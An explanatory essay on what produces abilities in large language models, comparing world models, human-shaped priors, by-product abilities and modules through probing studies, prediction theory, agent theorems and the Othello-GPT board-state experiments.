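# World models, human-shaped priors and modules in large pretrained models

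## The question and four possible answers

Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots. They can translate, write programs and play board games, mostly without anyone having built components for these tasks, and researchers disagree about what inside the models produces these abilities. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who wants to remove one dangerous ability from a model, or change one behavior without affecting the rest, needs to know whether abilities are separable.

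In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city with 1,024 named places scattered over a street grid 100 kilometres on a side. They further trained a small language model on sentences about this city. Some sentences gave the distance and compass bearing between two places, and others described the shortest route between two places, turn by turn. The training text included routes linking 200 of the places with the rest of the city, but no routes between any two of the 200. When the researchers asked for those missing routes, the model produced the exact shortest one 83.63% of the time.

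No sentence in the training text contained these answers, so the model put them together. It might hold something like a street map and search it. Or it might have no map and instead join familiar stretches of road, which is possible because a route between two places usually overlaps with routes between nearby places.

### Tokens, weights and activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. In a transformer, the design of most current language models, the vector at each position also draws on earlier positions. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) explains that every vector produces "keys", which determine where later positions draw information from, and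 "values", which supply that information. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

The model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how each layer transforms its vectors. They stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations, which are the vectors at a given layer, change with every input.

Pretraining sets the weights by next-token prediction. For a text with tokens x₁, …, x_T, it adjusts the weights to lower the sum of −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. Each term is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability. Post-training then adjusts the weights further. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rewards some of the model's own outputs, and the weights shift towards what earned the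 reward. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that next-token prediction was not designed to teach how an environment behaves. But ordinary text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so a model trained to predict it gets some training in predicting them.

Researchers study a network's internals with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from the activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see whether the output changes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate both with a network that Alec Radford and two colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in that network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and reading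 its value is the simplest kind of probe. Radford's group then intervened on the unit, and the network wrote negative continuations when they held it at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

### From Craik's small-scale model to a state space

The first candidate for what lies behind the routes is a world model, an idea with a long history in psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives there before acting. He used "model" in an engineer's sense, for anything that shares the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of several frequencies to follow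 the water level closely. In Craik's account, an organism thinks with a model by translating an outside event into symbols, working on the symbols, and translating the result back.

Early AI programmers wrote world models by hand. SHRDLU, a late-1960s program, answered questions about objects on a table using a built-in model of a world of blocks. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, handmade models did not scale up to realistic settings, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s. The current debate is about whether a world model has formed in a network's weights during training, without anyone writing it.

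The term "world model" now covers so much, from video generators to robot simulators, that Zhu finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". A minimal definition works best for experiments. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a state space Φ and a mapping φ that assigns each input x a state φ(x). The state contains the facts that determine what can happen next. In the invented city, Φ could be the set of street crossings and x a list of directions. "Three east, two north" and "two north, three east" from the same corner are different inputs with the same state. An output y is consistent with the world model if it depends on the input only through the state, y = g(φ(x)), so any road that can follow the first list of directions can also follow the second. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) takes a related approach,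 examining whether a network recovers, in some non-trivial way, the hidden variables that generated its data.

This definition doesn't require a model to have moving parts, as Craik's did. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, explains the difference using four kinds of model, which the computer scientist Jacob Andreas ranked by the questions they can answer. The simplest is a look-up table, which gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, can show both, but only a simulator can work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Li and colleagues deliberately require only the equivalent of a map, because they can state testable criteria for it. In the full sense, a world model is an internal representation of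 a domain's state and how that state changes, which the network uses to produce its outputs.

### Decoded, used, or good for new tasks

A claim that a network "has" a world model can be weak or strong, and a researcher can easily prove the weak version and then write as if they had proved the strong one.

The weakest version holds that the state can be decoded from the model's activations. If h(x) is the activations on input x, there is some simple function p, called the probe, such that p(h(x)) ≈ φ(x). In the invented city, Xia and colleagues trained a probe to predict coordinates from the model's activations on place names, when the model had seen only distances and bearings. On places held out from the probe's training, the average error was 1.18 kilometres, compared with 39.19 kilometres for the same model before any training on the city. The comparison matters because a probe can succeed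 by using structure already present in the data. Li and colleagues note that simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so a network that takes in these statistics may only be reproducing that picture. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none can recover it from the output either.

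A probe can decode a state that the network does not use. For example, the activations might fall into two parts, with the state in one part and the later layers reading only the other. The second version of the claim is therefore that the network uses the state, and showing this requires an intervention. Qin and colleagues gave language models short contexts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The models went on to treat Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. This shows that they represented a person's place in the family tree separately from the name, and that their answers depended on it. The models mostly held pairwise links, which they combined when a question required it, rather than one overall map.

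In the third version, the state supports tasks the network never trained on. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be but didn't help with other problems. Newton's laws, which use masses and relative velocities, gave the same orbits and much else. A network that has organised its knowledge around the right state should need only a few examples of a new task to settle on a rule that depends on that state. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when few examples leave many rules possible.

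Evidence can support the second claim while casting doubt on the third. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes recover spatial quantities from the middle layers of language models only moderately well (they account for at most 37 to 40% of the variance), and that copying activations from one run into a second reliably moves the second run's output towards the first run's path. But the features that carry this information overlap little between different kinds of spatial task. Transfer was also partial in the invented city. When Xia's group kept the 200 places out of the route training, so that the model learned about them only from distances and bearings, it gave no exact shortest routes between them. On average, its routes began 5.33 kilometres and ended 10.20 kilometres from the right spots, against more than 49 kilometres at both ends for a model without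 the training on distances. The model could use rough information about where the places were, but not well enough to navigate.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a network could pass all three tests and still fall short of human understanding of its domain. One of their examples comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When 641 is fed in, one domino never falls. Someone who only tracks the dominoes can explain this only by pointing out that its neighbours did not fall either. Someone who understands the machine will say that the domino stays up because 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics, where one can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Their last example is Bohr's theory of the atom, where one can picture electrons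 jumping between fixed orbits without grasping that the theory was meant to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies.

The natural reply is to count "the number is prime" as a state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the framework empty, because if anything can be a state, no failure can count against it. That objection is fair against loose talk of world models, but it has less force against the definitions above. A researcher who names the state in advance, allows only simple probes and then intervenes can fail to find it, whether the state is primality or a fallen domino. Gupta and Pruthi object to inferring "understands" from "has a world model", but they don't claim that AI systems cannot understand. We can still ask where the routes came from without making that inference.

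### Three other answers

A human-shaped prior is a tendency, inherited from human-made data, to expect and produce what people would. Someone who asks a chatbot the way from a real station to a real museum may get decent directions because the model produces the sort of directions people give, with main roads and landmarks. The prior explains very little in the invented city, because an algorithm computed the routes and no person ever walked there. At most, it accounts for the model's grasp of words like "north" before the experiment began. The prior also includes character, so a language model can keep up a persona with its own traits and style because its training text is full of people who have them.

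A by-product ability arises by accident from the data or the training method, without anyone training for it. For example, some web pages in the training data may print the same text in two languages, and a model that learns to predict those pages gets practice at translation. This answer concerns where an ability came from and leaves open what form it takes inside the network.

The last answer is that the ability belongs to a module, a part of the system that does one job and that researchers can remove or change with little effect on the rest. Engineers can build a module into a system, or training may produce one. Some game-playing and robotic systems have a separate component for predicting the environment. As Li and colleagues remark, the location of the world model in such a system is no mystery, because the designers put it there. A language model's design includes no route-planning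 component, so if the model has one, training produced it and researchers have to find it. Mixture-of-experts models fall in between. Their engineers build many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, but training determines what each expert does. Whether the boundaries between experts match the boundaries between jobs is therefore an empirical question.

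These answers can overlap because they do not all answer the same question. "World model" describes what the network represents, "module" describes how it is organised, and the other two describe where the ability came from. For example, a network could learn a street map by accident from human directions and keep it in one separable part. Still, for each answer, experimenters should see roughly the following if it were the whole truth about an ability.

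| Test | World model | Human-shaped prior | By-product ability | Module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Simple probes read the true state, and changing that state changes the output to match | Probes find what people would expect or say, even where that differs from the truth | No particular internal form; the clues lie in the training data | The relevant activity sits in a small set of parts |
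| Transfer | A few examples suffice for new tasks that depend on the same state | Good where human habits carry over, poor where the task is foreign to people | Reaches about as far as the accidental pattern did | New tasks that need the same job use the same part |
| Errors | Consistent with one another, like the errors of someone with a slightly wrong map | Resemble human errors | Patchy, and worse where the data lacked the accident | Damage to one part causes one kind of failure |
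| Removal of a capability | Harms every task that depends on the state | Difficult without harm to much else that came from human text | Works best at the source, by filtering the data before training | Clean: the ability goes and the rest stays |
| Narrow fine-tuning | A change to the state spreads to every answer that depends on it | Training on one trait may shift the whole persona | Side effects follow accidents of the new data | The change stays inside the part |

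### Bags of heuristics

The first column of predictions has a rival, which researchers call a "bag of heuristics", that can look very similar on familiar inputs. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives right answers on some inputs without representing why they are right. Mitchell recalls an image classifier for skin lesions that tended to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, because rulers and malignant lesions went together in the training photographs. One such rule can cause errors, but very many of them, each good for its own part of the problem, could add up to impressive performance. They would let a model piece together routes through a city without having a map of it.

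Success on ordinary questions therefore cannot distinguish a bag of heuristics from a world model. A successful probe does not quite settle the question either, because some of the rules may operate on a state that others ignore. The two behave differently when something changes that the rules never had to deal with. A model with a consistent map can plan around a closed street, but one language model gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets, and then its performance collapsed. Xia's model also recovered poorly when the experimenters pushed it off its path, and how well it recovered depended on what its training data had covered.

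In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (February 2025), Mitchell concluded that there was still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models, and that heuristics might explain even some of the results from narrowly trained networks. The results of later family-tree interventions by Qin's group are hard to explain by surface rules about names or word order, but these interventions cover only small structures that the prompt spells out.

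Li and colleagues also think many networks may combine a world model with assorted heuristics, as small networks that play Othello appear to do. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found this mixture in a small language model trained on random walks around grids. The model formed a map-like representation, but used a simple heuristic when it had seen only a few steps and turned to the map as the sequence grew longer. Models trained on shortest paths to a goal formed no such map and kept relying on the explicit directions in their input. All of these models were trained to predict movements on a grid, so whether a network has a world model may depend on its training set and, in the first model's case, on the length of the input.

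## What theory says a good predictor must learn

Log loss is the per-token average of the sum that pretraining lowers. The mathematics applies to any predictor, so we can work out what a perfect score would require without looking inside any network.

### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that after a history h the source of the text produces token x with probability p(x | h), while the model gives it probability q(x | h). The model's expected loss at that point splits in two:

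−Σ p(x | h) log q(x | h) = −Σ p(x | h) log p(x | h) + Σ p(x | h) log [p(x | h) / q(x | h)]

The sums run over all tokens x. On the right, −Σ p log p is the entropy of the source. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token.

A weather diary might read "dry" on 75% of days and "wet" on the others, at random. Its entropy is then 0.81 bits per day, using base-2 logarithms. This is the lowest expected loss a model can have, and only a model that gives the true odds achieves it. A model that gives each word 50% has an expected loss of 1 bit, so its divergence from the true odds is 0.19 bits. A model that gives "dry" 99% does worse, with an expected loss of 1.67 bits, even though it favours the more common word.

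The same split holds after every history, so the ideal predictor reproduces the source's probabilities after any history the source can produce. The source is whatever produced the training text, including any mistakes in it.

### Histories with different futures

A predictor that treats two histories alike must make the same prediction after both. If the true odds of what follows are different, it is wrong about at least one history. This also applies when the odds differ only at later steps.

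*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source called Zero-One-Random, which repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has three hidden states, Zero, One and Random, named after the digit due next. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know the hidden state and can only have a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. Before they read any digits, each probability is 1/3.

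Suppose the reader sees a 0. The source always prints 0 from state Zero and then moves to One. It prints 0 half the time from Random and then moves to Zero, and it never prints 0 from One. Multiplying these probabilities by the starting beliefs of 1/3 each gives 1/3 for being in One now and 1/6 for being in Zero. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives new beliefs of 2/3 for One and 1/3 for Zero. In general, if η is the row of beliefs and T(x) is the table of probabilities of printing x while moving from one state to another, the new belief is η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**), where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator makes the beliefs sum to one.

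| Digits seen | Belief in Zero | Belief in One | Belief in Random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After 01 and after 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a predictor that only had to predict that digit could treat the two histories as the same. But if the digit is 0, the histories become 010, which is always followed by 0, and 100, which is always followed by 1. A predictor that had discarded the difference would now have to guess. Predicting only the next digit therefore requires distinguishing fewer histories than predicting the whole future. Pretraining scores only next-token predictions, but it does so at every position, so discarding such a distinction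 eventually makes a later prediction worse.

If we group all histories that give the same odds for the whole future, the groups form a state space like the Φ defined earlier. Shai and colleagues point out that in chess or Othello these groups correspond to board positions. A network that grouped positions only by their legal next moves would merge some that have different futures, and Vafa's group found signs of this in some trained networks.

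This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries forward only a fixed-size summary of the tokens it has processed. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens at every step, so it could recompute a distinction when needed instead of storing it. Whether transformers store a belief state therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Looking for belief states

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from artificial sources and looked for belief states in the activations. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activations, which had 64 numbers each, to the correct belief states, and the regression's predictions formed the same fractal. The fractal became clearer over the course of training, and it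 also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3 the next-token odds contain the same information as the belief state, so this result can't show that the network kept anything more. Random-Random-XOR is a better test because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token odds. This source prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the true belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token odds poorly (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept information about the future beyond the next token. The full pattern appeared only in the joined activations of all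 the layers.

These experiments included no interventions, so they could not show that the networks used the belief states. The theory also doesn't imply that a network must represent beliefs linearly, since a hand-built transformer solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without doing so.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran a similar test on six open language models trained on ordinary data. They prompted the models with strings of 20,000 letters (F, Q and V) from 40 hidden-state sources. They had designed 30 of the sources for the study, so these were probably not in the models' training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes could then recover the belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and source. Predictions stayed about as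 good when the researchers put a suitable belief state into the part of the activations that the probes had identified, but became much worse when they put in an unrelated one.

This is good evidence that language models can form and use belief states about a source they have only just encountered. But Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and even then the predictions fell short of the ideal. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically made final predictions about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Its activations often contained more useful information than its outputs reflected.

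There is much less evidence from ordinary prose. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for similar shapes in a language model's activations, in which only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention. The search is difficult partly because a group of features can produce the same shape by dividing up the range of a single variable, without encoding any belief.

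### Text by many writers

The identity of the writer is also a hidden state. If writer w contributed a share P(w) of the text and produces history h with probability P_w(h), the definition of conditional probability gives

p(x | h) = Σ_w P(w | h) P_w(x | h), where P(w | h) is proportional to P(w) P_w(h).

The ideal prediction is therefore an average over writers, weighted by how much each wrote and how well each fits the text so far.

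Suppose two people wrote equal shares of the training text. The careful one misspells "definitely" 2% of the time and names Canberra as the capital of Australia 95% of the time, otherwise Sydney. The hasty one misspells the word 40% of the time and names each city half the time. With no other clues, the ideal predictor assigns Canberra a probability of (0.95 + 0.50) / 2 = 72.5%. If the text contains a misspelled "definitely", the odds are 20 to 1 that the hasty writer produced it, a probability of 95.2%, so the ideal prediction for Canberra falls to 0.048 × 0.95 + 0.952 × 0.50, or 52.1%. If each writer's misspellings are independent, a second one raises the odds to 400 to 1 and lowers the prediction to 50.1%.

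A model that kept giving Canberra a 95% probability after the first misspelling would be more accurate about geography, but its expected loss on that word would be 2.11 bits, compared with 1.00 for the model that imitates the probable writer. The objective therefore rewards imitating people, including their mistakes, which is the theoretical basis for a human-shaped prior. It also rewards learning to model writers as whole characters, since a writer's spelling and opinions help to predict each other.

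World models and human-shaped priors are therefore compatible in this theory. To match what people write, a predictor must track the world where they describe it accurately, and their errors as well where they don't. In Xia's invented city, the only "writer" was an algorithm that was always right, so imitating it meant describing the city accurately.

Shai and colleagues describe the users represented in training data in this way, and note that a model must infer from context who is writing and what state that writer is in. The F, Q and V experiments needed both kinds of inference, because the models first had to infer what kind of source their input came from. This doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred outputs, not for matching a source.

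### What samples can teach

Describing the best predictor doesn't tell us whether a learner could find the rules behind a source from examples. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts a negative result that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold's learner has a list of candidate languages, each a set of allowed strings. An opponent picks one and presents its strings in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string the learner guesses a language, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right one. Gold proved that for some quite simple families of languages, no method succeeds on every language in the family.

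An example with integers as strings shows why. One candidate language contains every integer, and the others contain all those from 0 up, from −1 up, from −2 up, and so on. The opponent lists 0, 1, 2 and onwards until the learner guesses "from 0 up", then adds −1 and continues until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then adds −2. A learner that never makes one of these guesses fails when that language is the true one. A learner that makes them all changes its guess forever as the opponent works through every integer.

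In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) required only that the learner reach a point after which it always produces new strings that belong to the language, without having to name the language. This is easy in the example, because a positive number larger than any so far is always valid. They proved that some method can do this for every list of candidate languages that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

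*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains how generating from the first candidate language that fits the examples can fail. If that candidate contains the whole true language plus some invalid strings, no correct example will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines, instead builds a chain of fitting languages, each contained in the ones before it, and generates from the last one it has reached. The true language eventually joins the chain, and every language after it is contained in it.

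A generator can therefore produce only valid continuations without having identified the rules that make them valid, so writing only grammatical sentences doesn't show that a model has found the grammar. Such a generator sacrifices breadth, meaning that it leaves out some of what the rules allow. For example, a generator that names only large positive numbers never produces a negative one, even if the rules allow it. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) discusses this trade-off between validity and breadth. Log loss is stricter, because it penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the source produces. Ordinary text is also much more helpful to a learner than Gold's opponent, because its frequencies are informative.

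### Can form teach meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate. Such a system sees the language but not the intent, which usually concerns something outside language.

In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough. But when the other islander, who has only some sticks, faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

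Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a language model could learn those relations from text. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen gave a formal reply in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). They proved that a perfect language model's probabilities determine which sentences entail which others, assuming speakers follow certain principles of cooperative conversation, such as not wasting words.

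I think the octopus story combines two problems. One is generalising to new situations. The octopus fails with the bear partly because nobody had discussed anything similar over the cable, whereas real training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks. The other is reference, which more text doesn't obviously solve. Distances and bearings can determine where every place in an invented city lies relative to the others, but they don't connect the word "north" to a direction anyone could walk in. Whether a model needs that connection depends on whether we are asking about understanding or correct answers.

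### When an agent must contain a world model

Other results start from success at tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 35% of the time. The agent can meet its goal by trying the action 20 times and reaching the state either at most k times or more than k times, but its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6, which has a 58% chance, and "at most k" when k is 7, which has a 60% chance. This switch shows that the true probability is near 7 in 20.

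If n is the greatest number of steps in the goals and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a fifty-fifty transition and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when n is 100 and 0.75 points when n is 10,000. The theorem assumes that the environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all reachable from one another. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and chooses without randomness. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent mastered longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them.

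Agents whose goals concern only the state right after their next action need not learn transition probabilities, since the same choices can be optimal whatever those probabilities are. This reasoning doesn't carry over to next-token prediction, which may seem equally short-sighted, because log loss makes a predictor report probabilities, while an agent only has to choose an action.

The conclusion is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The world model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations and goals to actions, but Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem would also apply to an enormous look-up table with the right move for every goal.

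In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if its decisions stay close to the best possible after a large set of changes to its environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The proof assumes that the agent decides well after changes to any of the environment's variables and is told which change has happened. It covers only decisions that don't alter the environment. Richens and Everitt add that an agent won't necessarily learn the causal model it needs. If two causal models fit the training data equally well, no amount of training on that data will reveal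 the right one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might need no knowledge of the underlying world.

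Nayebi's results in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) require an agent to perform well only on average. His result on memory closely resembles the argument about 01 and 10. If an agent's memory merges two histories that call for opposite, confident bets, the agent must do badly after at least one of them. He also derives "informational modularity", meaning that an agent which does well on several separate blocks of tests must preserve the distinctions each block requires. This does not show that the agent has modules in the sense of removable parts, because one tangled representation could preserve all the distinctions. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

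### Ability made of discrete pieces

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) makes the main theoretical case that models' abilities are made up of separate pieces. The paper seeks to explain why the loss of language models falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as the models grow. It hypothesizes that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and learn the most useful ones first. It also assumes that the frequencies with which the quanta are needed for prediction follow a power law.

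To see how this produces a smooth curve, suppose the k-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and that lacking it raises the loss by the same amount each time. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining excess loss is proportional to the sum of 1/k^(α+1) over all k greater than n, which is roughly 1/(αn^α). With α = 1, going from 10 quanta to 100 reduces that sum from 0.095 to 0.010, about tenfold. The curve looks smooth even though each skill arrives in a jump, because it averages over many small jumps.

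Some evidence fits the quanta model. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. But according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), although the quanta model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size, it usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, since most tasks improve gradually and, under the quanta model, would each have to depend on many quanta. Even if a network learns a skill all at once, it needn't store the skill in one place or in a form that anyone can remove cleanly.

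### What finite training finds

A real network has limited data and size, and its training stops before it reaches the lowest possible loss. Distinctions that rarely matter have little effect on its loss. Merging 010 with 100 adds a full bit of loss whenever the difference matters, but if a similar distinction in ordinary text matters once in a million tokens, missing it raises the average loss by only a millionth of a bit. A network could miss many such distinctions and still have an excellent loss, so it could be relying on a bag of heuristics.

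Even a perfect score on the training distribution would not fully determine how a network behaves outside it. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory of ideal prediction does not determine whether or how a trained network will generalise to sequences it never saw in training. For example, Zero-One-Random can never produce 000, and the formula for updating beliefs divides by zero for that string. A trained network will still output probabilities for the next digit, but we would have to run it to find out what they are.

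## Board states inside models trained on games

To check whether a trained network tracks the state behind its data, researchers need to know that state exactly, and in board games they can. The list of moves determines where every piece stands, so software can compute the position after each move and compare it with what a probe reads from the network. The network receives only the moves, not the board or the rules, so any representation of the board inside it must have come from training.

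*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) made the original case for this approach. It trained transformers on chess games in a notation that writes each move as a starting square and a destination, such as "e2e4". Researchers can therefore test a model without probes by giving it a game and a starting square, then checking whether it adds a destination that the piece on that square could reach. The models appeared to track the board, but the study did not look for the board state in their activations.

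### A board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for board states inside a model trained on Othello, which they chose because its rules are simpler than those of chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the move list does not record these changes.

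Othello-GPT had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on about 110,000 games played by humans, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

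Memorisation can't explain the first result. The researchers trained another model on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the model's best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network.

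To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues picked one disc in a position and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output changed to the opposite colour. They had to repeat the adjustment at successive layers because later layers tended to restore the original disc. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59). Such boards never appeared in training, so the model can't have learned their legal moves separately.

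### Could the probe have worked out the board?

Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that these results did not impress her at first. The probe, unlike Othello-GPT, was trained on board positions. The activations might contain only a compressed copy of the move list. Since the moves determine the board, a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board from that copy, even if Othello-GPT had not.

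The same kind of probe failed on a network with random weights, which partly answers the objection. But random weights may scramble the moves so badly that no probe of that size could use them. The interventions are better evidence, although the researchers used the same nonlinear probe to decide how to change the activations.

A linear probe would largely remove the worry, because it only takes weighted sums of the activations and can't follow chains of captures. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one that worked on the same network by changing only the labels. Their probe classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" or "white". Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%.

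A little algebra explains the jump. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for one belonging to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A network can store m and t in separate directions of its activations, but no weighted sum of the two equals their product. A linear probe for "black" therefore fails on such a network, even though m and t together determine the colour.

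*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probe scores with a floor, the accuracy someone could reach by knowing which discs the players had placed and ignoring all captures. The linear black/white probe, at 75%, scored below that floor. The linear "mine"/"yours" probe covered 92% of the distance from the floor to perfect accuracy, so it must be picking up the results of captures.

Linear probes also made editing simple. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine" on that square to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reproduced the probes and achieved near-perfect edits. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe succeeds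 even on an Othello model with a single layer. Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence, and became surer of her new view after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the claims of Nanda's group.

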